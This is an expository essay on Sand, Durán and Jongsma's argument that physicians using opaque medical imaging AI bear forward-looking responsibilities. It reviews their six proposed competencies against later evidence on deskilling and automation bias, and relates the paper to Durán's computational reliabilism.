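# Sand, Durán and Jongsma on physicians' responsibility for medical AI

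## The debate over opaque medical AI and the paper's answer

In *Responsibility beyond design* (2021), Martin Sand, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that good design cannot by itself make medical AI ethically acceptable, because the outcome also depends on the physicians who use it. Medical AI is software, usually trained by machine learning, that supports diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The article covers systems that analyze medical images such as X-rays, MRI scans and microscope slides of tissue. It proposes six competencies for the radiologists (doctors who interpret scans) and pathologists (doctors who examine tissue) who use them.

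Sand teaches ethics of technology at Delft University of Technology, where Durán works on the philosophy of science and computing. Jongsma is a bioethicist at the University Medical Center Utrecht. In 2020/21 all three were in the group *Accountability in Medical Autonomous Expert Systems* at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), together with the logician Giuseppe Primiero and the computer scientist and philosopher Sander Beckers. Most of the group's programme concerned explanation. Beckers, on his NIAS page, asked how anyone could rely on medical AI without understanding how it reaches its decisions. Sand's NIAS project instead started with the skills physicians need to use such systems responsibly, and the article grew out of that work. It was published online in June 2021 and in print in February 2022, in a special issue of the journal *Bioethics* on the promises and challenges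 of medical AI.

### Opacity and two kinds of responsibility

Most systems of this kind are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Developers train the network on images that people have already labelled, such as retinas with and without diabetic eye disease, adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels. Testing it on new labelled images then shows how often the network is right but not why. An algorithm is opaque, or a "black box", when no human can follow or survey its steps from input to output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot tell how the training data produced the weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output.

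Ploug and Holm (2025) point out in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that publishing all of a model's weights would give a complete but useless explanation, since many of the weights mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers therefore build simplified explanations. A heat map, for example, colours the region of a scan that most affected the output, but it does not show which feature in that region mattered.

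Sand and his co-authors write that the demand for accuracy has pushed developers towards opaque models, which seem to be more accurate but are harder to interpret. How far explainability and accuracy conflict depends on what "explainable" means. If a human must be able to step through every calculation, deep networks don't qualify, and requiring explainability reduces accuracy. Under weaker definitions, a model may be explainable without being any less accurate.

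Opacity troubles ethicists largely because it makes blame hard to assign after a mistake. If a system misses a tumour, patients, courts and hospitals want to know who is responsible, and many writers conclude that someone must be able to reconstruct the algorithm's workings to trace the failure. Accountability is then treated as a feature for engineers to build in. Sand and colleagues use the term backward-looking responsibility for answering for harm that has already happened. They contrast it with forward-looking responsibility, a notion they take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, which covers the duties, competencies and virtues meant to prevent harm. A radiologist, for example, would have a duty to know what the system tends to miss. Such duties are often loosely worded, which Sand and colleagues consider an advantage because professionals can adapt them to the situation. They matter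 most when a physician can neither confirm nor refute the system's output.

### Ethics built into the design

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth defend the most ambitious form of the design approach. As Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) summarise the programme in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, people give exact definitions of values such as fairness and privacy, and engineers write these into the algorithm as constraints. Instead of policing algorithms from outside, Kearns and Roth want to "fix them from the inside". This approach has considerable merit because designers can correct problems that a doctor at the bedside cannot, such as biased training data or a breach of privacy during development, and the correction reaches every hospital that installs the system.

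Sand and colleagues think this approach has crowded out everything else, and they draw on Hagendorff (2019), who reviewed AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He found that guidelines most often mention values for which technical fixes exist or look feasible. In his view, their writers treat technical artefacts as "isolated entities" for experts to optimise, and often neglect the wider setting in which people use them. He also doubted that the guidelines affect practice much, since nothing enforces them.

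This evidence only loosely supports the charge of a blind spot. The guidelines concern AI in general and only occasionally discuss medicine, and they do not ignore people altogether. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, which summarises the published version of the review, 54% of 22 guidelines mention human oversight, control or auditing, compared with 82% each for privacy and fairness. Hagendorff's remedy is also broader than physicians' skills, since he wants attention to care, welfare and ecological networks.

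Sand and colleagues' main reply to the design approach, which does not depend on the survey, is that even the best-designed technology fails in unskilled hands. Later evidence gives this some support. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) reports that practitioners who use models that highlight explainability seem to become worse at spotting and correcting the models' major errors, perhaps through overconfidence. A feature added for ethical reasons can therefore make a model more dangerous to use. A defender of the design approach could answer that this is bad design, and that designers are also responsible for the interface and how people react to it. That is fair, but the defender then concedes that designers must know how competent the users are.

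### Accuracy as an excuse for opacity

Sand and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex John London for the view that high accuracy can make opacity acceptable. London points out that doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century, and lithium for mood disorders for half a century, without knowing how the drugs worked. Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, which clinical trials later showed to be false. If testing is how doctors tell good treatments from bad ones, it should also be how they judge algorithms, and a hospital that picks a simpler but less accurate model will miss more diagnoses.

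London accepts some accurate black boxes, but he wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, and he wants its accuracy checked again after deployment.

Critics have raised two objections to the position. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reject the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice", because clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they cannot. Greater accuracy seems to help nobody if doctors don't use the system. The second objection, which *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reports in its survey of the debate, concerns the analogy with drugs. Trial results for a drug often carry over to ordinary care, but a machine-learning model may perform much worse in another hospital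 in the same city because the data there differ from its training data.

Sand and colleagues allow that accuracy might override the remaining worries about opacity if there are safeguards, by which they mean the forward-looking responsibilities of physicians. This fits with *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma 2021), which bases trust in opaque systems on their reliability. The disagreement with London is therefore narrower than "accuracy versus explanation", since both sides want checks. London relies mainly on institutions that validate a system and limit its use, whereas Sand and colleagues add a physician who can notice when a validated system is unreliable for a particular patient.

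### Radiologists as information specialists

In 2016 the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that radiology and pathology merge into one profession of "information specialists". Their argument starts with workload. *Radiologists and pathologists as information specialists*, a report on the proposal, gives their example of a patient with multiple injuries, whose CT scan alone can leave a radiologist with 4,000 images to read. Under the proposal, AI would take over simple tasks, such as screening CT scans for lung cancer, and the specialist would interpret the results in light of the patient's whole situation and advise on further tests. Jha and Topol suggested that one specialist could handle screening for an African town. Topol later added that radiologists would have time to talk with patients and could become "master explainers".

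Sand and colleagues doubt the last part, because radiologists mostly report to other clinicians and have little practice talking to patients. Their central objection is that anyone supervising an AI system must be able to assess the same scans, so the skill of reading images needs more attention than before.

Sand, Durán and Jongsma overstate the view they oppose when they say that Jha and Topol think the new specialists need not learn to interpret scans at all. According to AuntMinnie's detailed news report on the proposal, *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?*, the specialists would keep visual skills for the tasks that AI cannot perform. The objection still applies in a more precise form, because a radiologist who practises only on what the software cannot do loses the ability to check what it does. *Changes in Radiology Due to Artificial Intelligence That Can Attract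 Medical Students* (2023) describes a middle position, in which an information specialist combines many sources of data and still reviews the original images.

### The patient's right to contest

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient's perspective. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but that right means little without information to support an objection. They therefore interpret explainability as effective contestability, meaning that patients must be able to obtain four kinds of information.

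| What the patient may contest | What the patient needs to know |
|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Which types of data the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | What data the system learned from, who labelled them, and how developers tested for bias |
| Performance | How accurate the system is and how anyone measured it; the key indicators behind this diagnosis, the alternatives, and what would reopen the question |
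| Division of labour | What the AI did, what the professionals did, and who holds legal responsibility |

The scheme is attractive largely because it places few requirements on the algorithm's inner workings, so Ploug and Holm can claim that it does not reduce accuracy. It also addresses patients' worries. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), many focus-group participants doubted the quality of the data behind AI systems, and participants also feared that commercial motives would lead to poor validation.

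Against this Sand and colleagues raise several objections:

- The scheme leaves unclear whether radiologists, nurses or administrators must supply the information.
- A right to fend off harm permits the patient to act when harm approaches, but it obliges nobody to prevent the harm.
- The burden of understanding data and algorithms falls mainly on the patient, who is no expert.
- Treatment based on a flawed diagnosis that nobody has noticed falls outside the scheme.

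The first and third of these objections are weaker than they look. Ploug and Holm explicitly say that contestability creates duties for developers and for the organisations that buy the systems. Those organisations must also train staff to provide the information and to help patients see whether they have grounds for a challenge. The objection about unnoticed errors seems stronger. A woman whose mammogram the system wrongly clears has no reason to contest the result until the harm has happened. Preventing that harm would have required someone with the skill to catch the error earlier.

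The two camps have since moved closer. Ploug and Holm conclude in their 2025 article that current explainability methods leave many reasonable questions from patients unanswered, and that professionals need training to find out what puzzles a patient and respond to it. Sand and colleagues had asked for forward-looking duties of this kind.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning of Sand and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

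1. A medical AI system is ethically acceptable in practice only if its use does not expose patients to avoidable harm.
2. Whether it does so depends on the competence of its users as well as on its design.
3. So good design is not enough, and the users must be competent too.
4. In image-based diagnosis, the users are physicians.
5. Whoever uses a system that can harm patients has a duty to acquire the competence to use it safely.
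6. So physicians have a forward-looking duty to acquire that competence.

Steps 1 to 3 are easy to establish, because one clear case is enough to show that something is insufficient. A radiologist might run a flawless detector of prostate cancer, get a negative result, and tell the patient that he is free of disease. Kearns and Roth could accept the point without giving up anything important.

The rest of the argument is harder to defend because step 4 describes how hospitals currently divide the work, and they could divide it differently. IDx-DR, a diabetic eye-disease system the paper mentions, produces its result without an eye specialist reading the image. Sand and colleagues concede that other professionals or interdisciplinary teams might be better suited to some of the tasks, but add that this would not undermine the importance of their list. They are right, since somebody would still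 need the competencies, but the conclusion would then be about hospitals and their staff rather than physicians in particular.

Physicians' existing duties support step 5. They must already benefit their patients and protect them from harm, and using a new tool does not remove these duties. Sand's NIAS project gives another reason. People are not usually accountable for what they could not have known, but wilful ignorance is no excuse, so a physician who could have learned a system's limits and chose not to cannot easily use its opacity as a defence. *Meaningful Responsibilisation* (2026) likewise ties physicians' responsibility for AI to their expertise and professional role, while warning that medical staff can become scapegoats for what AI causes.

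The same reasoning also limits the duty. Gundersen and Bærøe note that doctors have no direct control over misconduct during development and cannot properly explain to patients reasoning they cannot inspect. Step 5 therefore securely supports only a fairly modest conclusion, that a physician should not rely on a system unsupervised without knowing how to use it. Sand and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves for doctors in training. Their six competencies go further, and each needs its own defence, especially since Sand and colleagues also warn against overburdening physicians.

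Sand and colleagues describe design questions and professional responsibilities as complementary, and suggest that thinking about these responsibilities can improve design. For instance, a radiologist can hardly watch for declining accuracy unless the system records its outputs and the hospital reports back which patients turned out to be ill.

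## The six competencies asked of physicians

### Entrustable professional activities

Sand and colleagues add their six competencies to a scheme that medical educators increasingly use to train specialists. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of medical work, such as interpreting a scan, that a trainee may do unsupervised once judged competent at it. Supervisors usually decide this after watching the trainee several times, and they also consider general abilities such as knowing when to ask for help. For each activity, a trainee is at one of five levels:

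1. The trainee watches but does not do the task.
2. The trainee does it under a supervisor's direct and active guidance.
3. The trainee does it alone, and a supervisor comes quickly on request.
4. The supervisor checks from a distance or afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

A working group of radiology educators met in 2015 to write a list of professional activities for their own field. Deitte and colleagues' *Entrustable Professional Activities* (2016) names ten: choosing the right examination and protocol, working in a team with other professions, interpreting images and ranking the possible diagnoses, communicating results, recommending next steps, obtaining consent and performing procedures, managing patients afterwards, finding evidence to answer clinical questions, behaving professionally, and identifying system failures. The group meant the list as a starting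 point for discussion.

Sand and colleagues object that this list covers only failures in how people work together and includes no technical competence. Under it, radiologists do not even have to explain how an MRI scanner produces its images, although many writers demand this kind of explanation for AI.

The gap is narrower than it sounds. The tenth activity could include software failures, and other training documents cover technical matters. McGill University's *Entrustable Professional Activities for Diagnostic Radiology* includes the use of information systems and image archives. The *Supplemental Guide for Diagnostic Radiology* from ACGME-I, the international arm of the American body that accredits specialist training, has sections on radiation safety, MRI safety and informatics. But the gap remains for AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) finds broad agreement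 on what radiologists should know about AI but no consensus across training programmes.

It is also doubtful whether all six additions are EPAs. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* explains that an EPA describes work that a professional must do, while a competency describes a quality of the person. A supervisor can watch a trainee explain a result to a patient and then sign it off, but can't do the same with the trainee's awareness of their own declining skill. The original list doesn't strictly follow this distinction either, since "behaves professionally" is hardly a unit of work. The limited use of EPAs in practice probably matters more. *Entrustable professional activities in Finnish radiology training* cites a European survey with responses from 38 countries, of which only 21% used EPAs in radiology and another 26% planned to.

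### Reporting uncertainty to patients

The first competency is a duty to tell patients how uncertain the system's result is. If a system detects disease that no human can see in the image, a radiologist who recommends treatment relies on a finding she cannot point to. Sand and colleagues therefore want her to report the system's sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and to explain how she extrapolated from earlier tests to this patient.

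On their own, these two rates can badly mislead. Sand and colleagues give no numerical example, so take an invented system with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, and 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Negative result | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct, or about 8%. A patient who hears "90%" may well conclude that she almost certainly has the disease, although the result has raised her chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12. The share of positive results that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 10% of these people had it, there would be 900 true and 900 false positives, so half of the positive results would be correct. A system tested on a group with many ill patients will therefore look more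 trustworthy than it is in screening.

The physician should therefore tell a patient with a positive result that most people with this result do not have the disease, which further test could settle the matter, and whether the error rates come from an experiment or from ordinary clinics. A patient with a negative result still has about a 1 in 900 chance of having the disease. That figure covers only the disease the system looks for, so she could have a different disease that is visible in the same image.

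In 2021 Sand and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested only a few medical AI systems in real clinical settings. That is now out of date, at least for some uses. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with standard reading (1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

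Even more trials have tested AI in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) by 8.1 percentage points. Some of the extra detection is of little use. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, and removing these may do nothing to prevent cancer.

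A radiologist using a system backed by this sort of evidence can give patients much better numbers than Sand, Durán and Jongsma expected. She can't do this for many other systems because, according to Sánchez, prospective evaluation of systems already in use is still uncommon.

### Judging outputs and inputs

The second competency is to recognise when an output is unreasonable given the input. In Sand and colleagues' deliberately exaggerated example, physicians should be sceptical if a system suggests prostate cancer on the basis of a brain scan. To catch less absurd errors, physicians need to know roughly which outputs to expect from a given procedure, and why and how the underlying data were collected.

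This check works well for gross errors but fails for subtle ones. Suppose a system marks a patch of lung as malignant and the radiologist sees nothing there. Cancer can occur in that spot, so the output is plausible whether or not it is true. Missed disease is even harder to catch, because "nothing found" is plausible for almost any scan. Sand and his co-authors justify the first competency by pointing to systems that detect what humans cannot. This creates some tension between the two competencies, because a plausibility check is weakest where such systems have the most to offer.

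Even without seeing what the system detected, the physician can order a different kind of test, compare the output with symptoms and earlier scans, or fall back on the system's known error rates. Rejecting whatever looks wrong to her would be a mistake if the system is usually right. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, now an old language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. One possible explanation, which the trial did not test, is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it, whereas a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot.

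The third competency, knowing the input data and its quality, combines two different tasks. One is judging the image of the patient at hand, which radiologists are well placed to do. Sand and colleagues give the example of the relationship between image quality and accuracy, and they hope that caution about inputs will keep radiologists alert to spurious outputs. However, AI can still be useful when an image is difficult. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), AI brought notable improvements in scans of obese patients, which are typically harder to read.

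The other task is to understand the data that developers used for training, which may be deficient or may not match the hospital's own patients. Physicians depend on what developers disclose, and even full disclosure may not reveal the flaw. Sánchez recounts an audit, using data on 49,618 patients, of a commercial algorithm that selected people for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on equally ill Black patients, it systematically overlooked them, and the doctors who used it had no way to see this.

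Checking training data may therefore be a better task for whoever buys the system than for whoever reads the scan. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (2025), a syllabus from four radiology, imaging informatics and medical physics societies, similarly lists separate competencies for users, purchasers, developers, and clinicians who advise developers.

### Skill decline

The fourth competency is awareness of one's own experience and of any decline in one's skills. Sand and colleagues argue that radiologists become more accurate with practice, so they may get worse if software regularly reads images for them. Radiologists must therefore keep practising even when the system is reliable.

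In 2021 this was mostly a reasonable conjecture. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 22 articles on the subject, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. They also distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill someone had, from "upskilling inhibition", where trainees never acquire the skill because the machine handles the cases they would have learned from. Upskilling inhibition seems more relevant to a list of EPAs, since trainees have less skill to lose, but the wording of the fourth competency covers only deskilling.

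Budzyń and colleagues then reported what they believe is the first evidence that exposure to AI harms a measure that matters to patients. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software's introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

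This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI might explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about equally frequent in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. If AI did make these doctors less attentive, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas.

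A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after removal, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for other factors. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they showed no measurable learning or loss of skill afterwards.

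The two results are compatible. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, particularly among the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

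The Polish figures raise a problem for the remedy that Sand and his co-authors propose. After AI arrived, doctors in the study still did nearly half of the recorded examinations without it (648, against 734 with it). If AI caused the fall from 28% to 22%, regular unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. I expect hospitals will need to measure unaided performance, since a doctor is unlikely to notice a change of that size by introspection.

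### Automation bias

Sand and colleagues put automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, under the same competency. The evidence for automation bias in image reading is stronger than the evidence for deskilling, though most of it comes from experiments.

The best-known experiment is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and sorted them into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

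| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in practice, because real systems err much less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient's health depended on the readings. They still show that expertise protects only partially, though a smaller experiment was more encouraging about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

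A system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI support and 39% with it.

Doctors may also judge an image correctly and still act on wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainees misleading risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. None of the six competencies quite covers this error, since the trainees understood the image but then made the wrong management decision.

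Some evidence points away from deference. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a human. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), only 2 of 65 radiologists surveyed said they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. People who say they distrust a tool may still be swayed by it, but the survey suggests that undue rejection is also a risk, whereas the fourth competency mentions only overreliance.

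Knowing about automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Trained physicians can therefore still be misled, which is a serious difficulty for a competency defined as awareness. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped somewhat.

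### Task specificity and monitoring

The fifth competency is to understand that a system does only the task it was built for. A radiologist looks for many conditions in one image, whereas the systems of 2021 typically looked for one. Sand and colleagues point out that a negative result from a prostate-cancer detector therefore does not rule out other cancers.

The assumption that each system performs a single task is partly out of date. The system in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* checks for several abnormalities of the heart, the stomach and the position of organs. It raised readers' performance from 68.9% to 90.0% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. General-purpose models that accept images will comment on almost any scan, including on conditions nobody has tested them for.

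The fifth competency is harder to meet when a system covers many findings, because the physician needs to know its error rates for each. A long list of cleared findings also makes "nothing found" more persuasive. When the fetal ultrasound system missed an abnormality, readers followed the system in 70% of cases, and they accepted 76% of its false alarms. False alarms also add up. A system that checks for 20 unrelated findings, with a hypothetical specificity of 99% for each, would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of healthy people.

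The sixth competency is to assess, monitor and report the system's outputs over time. Sand and colleagues give two reasons. A system's performance may change when it learns from new cases or when its developer updates it, and the change is not guaranteed to be an improvement. Attackers may also tamper with networked software without leaving physical traces.

They add that nobody was developing continuously learning devices at the time. It is unclear whether that is still true in late 2026, but ordinary updates justify monitoring either way.

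It is less clear that the physician using the system can do the monitoring. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had seen those alerts one patient at a time, but discovering the failure required comparing the model's outputs with the eventual diagnoses of thousands of patients.

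## How the paper relates to Durán's view of trust and reliability

A physician who checks inputs and watches for errors must still decide whether to believe a result that she cannot explain. Durán's answer is computational reliabilism, the view that belief in an algorithm's output is justified when the algorithm is reliable, even if it is opaque. He first developed this view for computer simulations, then applied it to medicine in an article with Jongsma about when a physician may believe an output. Journals accepted that article and the one with Sand within six weeks of each other in early 2021. The article with Sand is about what a physician must be able to do with an output.

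### Computational reliabilism

Durán's view starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, and that cup tastes no worse than one from a reliable machine, but the reliable machine's next cup is more likely to be good. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this to computers. A reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that got its first results right by luck.

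Durán and Jongsma illustrate the definition with "dose-AI", an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is right 95% of the time and a rival 60%, both may get the first patient's dose right, but only dose-AI gives the staff good reason to believe its next dose will be right. But the definition only compares the two systems. It sets no minimum for how often a system must be right, and a 5% rate of wrong chemotherapy doses could be intolerable.

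The staff also need evidence that dose-AI is reliable, and they cannot get it by reading the algorithm. Durán and Formanek therefore propose four reliability indicators from outside the algorithm's inner workings. Durán and Jongsma discuss these indicators only in general terms, so the dosing examples here are illustrations.

| Indicator | What it involves | Possible evidence for dose-AI |
|---|---|---|
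| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | Its doses agree with worked cases and with what happened to treated patients |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether differently built models agree | A separately developed model recommends similar doses |
| History of (un)successful implementations | Looking at how the methods behind the system have fared before | Earlier dosing software used the same methods without serious failures |
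| Expert knowledge | Drawing on specialists' judgement | Oncologists and pharmacists find the doses sensible |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence because these methods rest on mathematics. They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma nevertheless focus mostly on expert knowledge, since medicine depends so heavily on experts. It seems odd to rely on a weak indicator where mistakes can kill. Their best defence is that a system's reliability varies between institutions, and local experts may notice a mismatch that the developer's tests did not cover.

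They also concede that some of the indicators need adjusting, because Durán and Formanek designed them for simulations. Programmers can check a simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve, but a network trained to recognise tumours has no such equations.

### The argument against transparency tools

Many people would rather make the algorithm transparent, using a second program to show which variables produced the output. Durán and Jongsma argue that this only moves the problem. Their example is an algorithm that classifies skin lesions, and the argument goes roughly like this:

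1. A dermatologist cannot survey the classifier, so she uses a transparency tool.
2. The tool produces a heat map or a set of rules relating a mole's size, shape and colour to the diagnosis.
3. This gives her a reason to trust the classifier only if the tool represents the classifier correctly.
4. The tool is itself an opaque algorithm, and it may leave out variables that matter.
5. So she now needs a reason to trust the tool.

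This argument works against anyone who treats a heat map as proof. It is less convincing against transparency in general, because researchers can test a tool without surveying it. They can alter the features it marks as important and see whether the classifier's diagnosis changes. Some algorithms also follow short, readable rules and need no second tool to explain them. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on such algorithms might defeat the purpose of using AI, but that worry is about performance and does not support step 4.

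Computational reliabilism also has a regress. Goldman does not require people to know that their methods are reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the indicators. If a hospital relies on a validation test, someone must be able to say why the test is reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, still count freedom from the regress as an advantage of computational reliabilism over transparency. They could reply that validation ends in something outside any algorithm, such as a biopsy result, but then a transparency tool that had passed comparable tests would be good evidence too.

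The 2021 article is also inconsistent about whether transparency is needed. The abstract calls more transparency "not always necessary", but a later passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. The response to reviewers does not address the wording, but it calls computational reliabilism "a genuine alternative to transparency", which makes sense only if transparency is optional. The article's later passage probably means that transparency can serve as one more indicator of reliability.

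### Durán's three types of indicator

In *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026), Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers error rates, data handling, testing and the record of the methods used.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers how well the system incorporates accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers the debates, replications and other scrutiny through which communities accept or reject a system.

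Durán argues that good technical performance is not enough to justify believing a system's output, and gives the example of a network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its makers reported a score of 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But nothing in the network connected facial features to any accepted theory of crime, so the score gave no reason to believe that anyone was a criminal.

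A medical example shows why scrutiny by users also matters. A model for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. Physicians tend to assume that such a model compares patients who receive the same care, but this one reflected differences in care. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores might have deprived them of the treatment that kept their risk low.

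Durán also changed the definition before publication. In the chapter's preprint, *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. The published chapter instead requires a reliable "algorithmic system", which includes the social and technical setting as well as the code. If a hospital's radiologists are part of that setting, their competence affects whether the system is reliable.

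### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma hold that justified belief in an algorithm's output is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. Their main example is late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection in preterm babies. If an algorithm detects a raised risk in a baby who has no symptoms, physicians who all put safety first would still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, and would therefore treat some babies who would never have fallen ill. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects that are acceptable only if the baby develops the infection, but they would treat some infections too late.

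A better algorithm would not settle the matter. Suppose the algorithm correctly puts the baby's risk of infection at 20%. A physician who considers late treatment of a real infection ten times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics should treat when the risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A colleague who considers it only three times as bad should treat above 1 in 4, or 25%. So the first physician would treat this baby and the second would wait, although both believe the prediction. They may disagree partly about facts, such as how dangerous a short delay is, and a clinical trial could narrow that part of the disagreement. The rest is about how to weigh the harms, and the baby's parents may have views about that too.

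This leaves doctors with a decision to make, and Durán and Jongsma think doctors can be held responsible for it. They reject the argument that nobody can hold doctors responsible for algorithms they don't understand. Doctors often can't fully explain how MRI scanners work, but they already answer for mistakes made with them because they understand and control the machines well enough.

### Where the two articles meet

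Sand and colleagues do not mention computational reliabilism in their abstract, keywords or opening argument. But they remark that even the best technologies fail to "perform reliably" in unskilled hands, so they treat reliability as depending partly on the user.

Durán and Jongsma make the connection explicit in their response to reviewers. They describe medical AI as a socio-technical system and cite their article with Sand for the claim that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it. They then explain what this means for training and repeat the competencies concerning outputs, input data and skill decline. They agree with another commentator, Lang, that it would be too much to expect physicians to be programmers as well.

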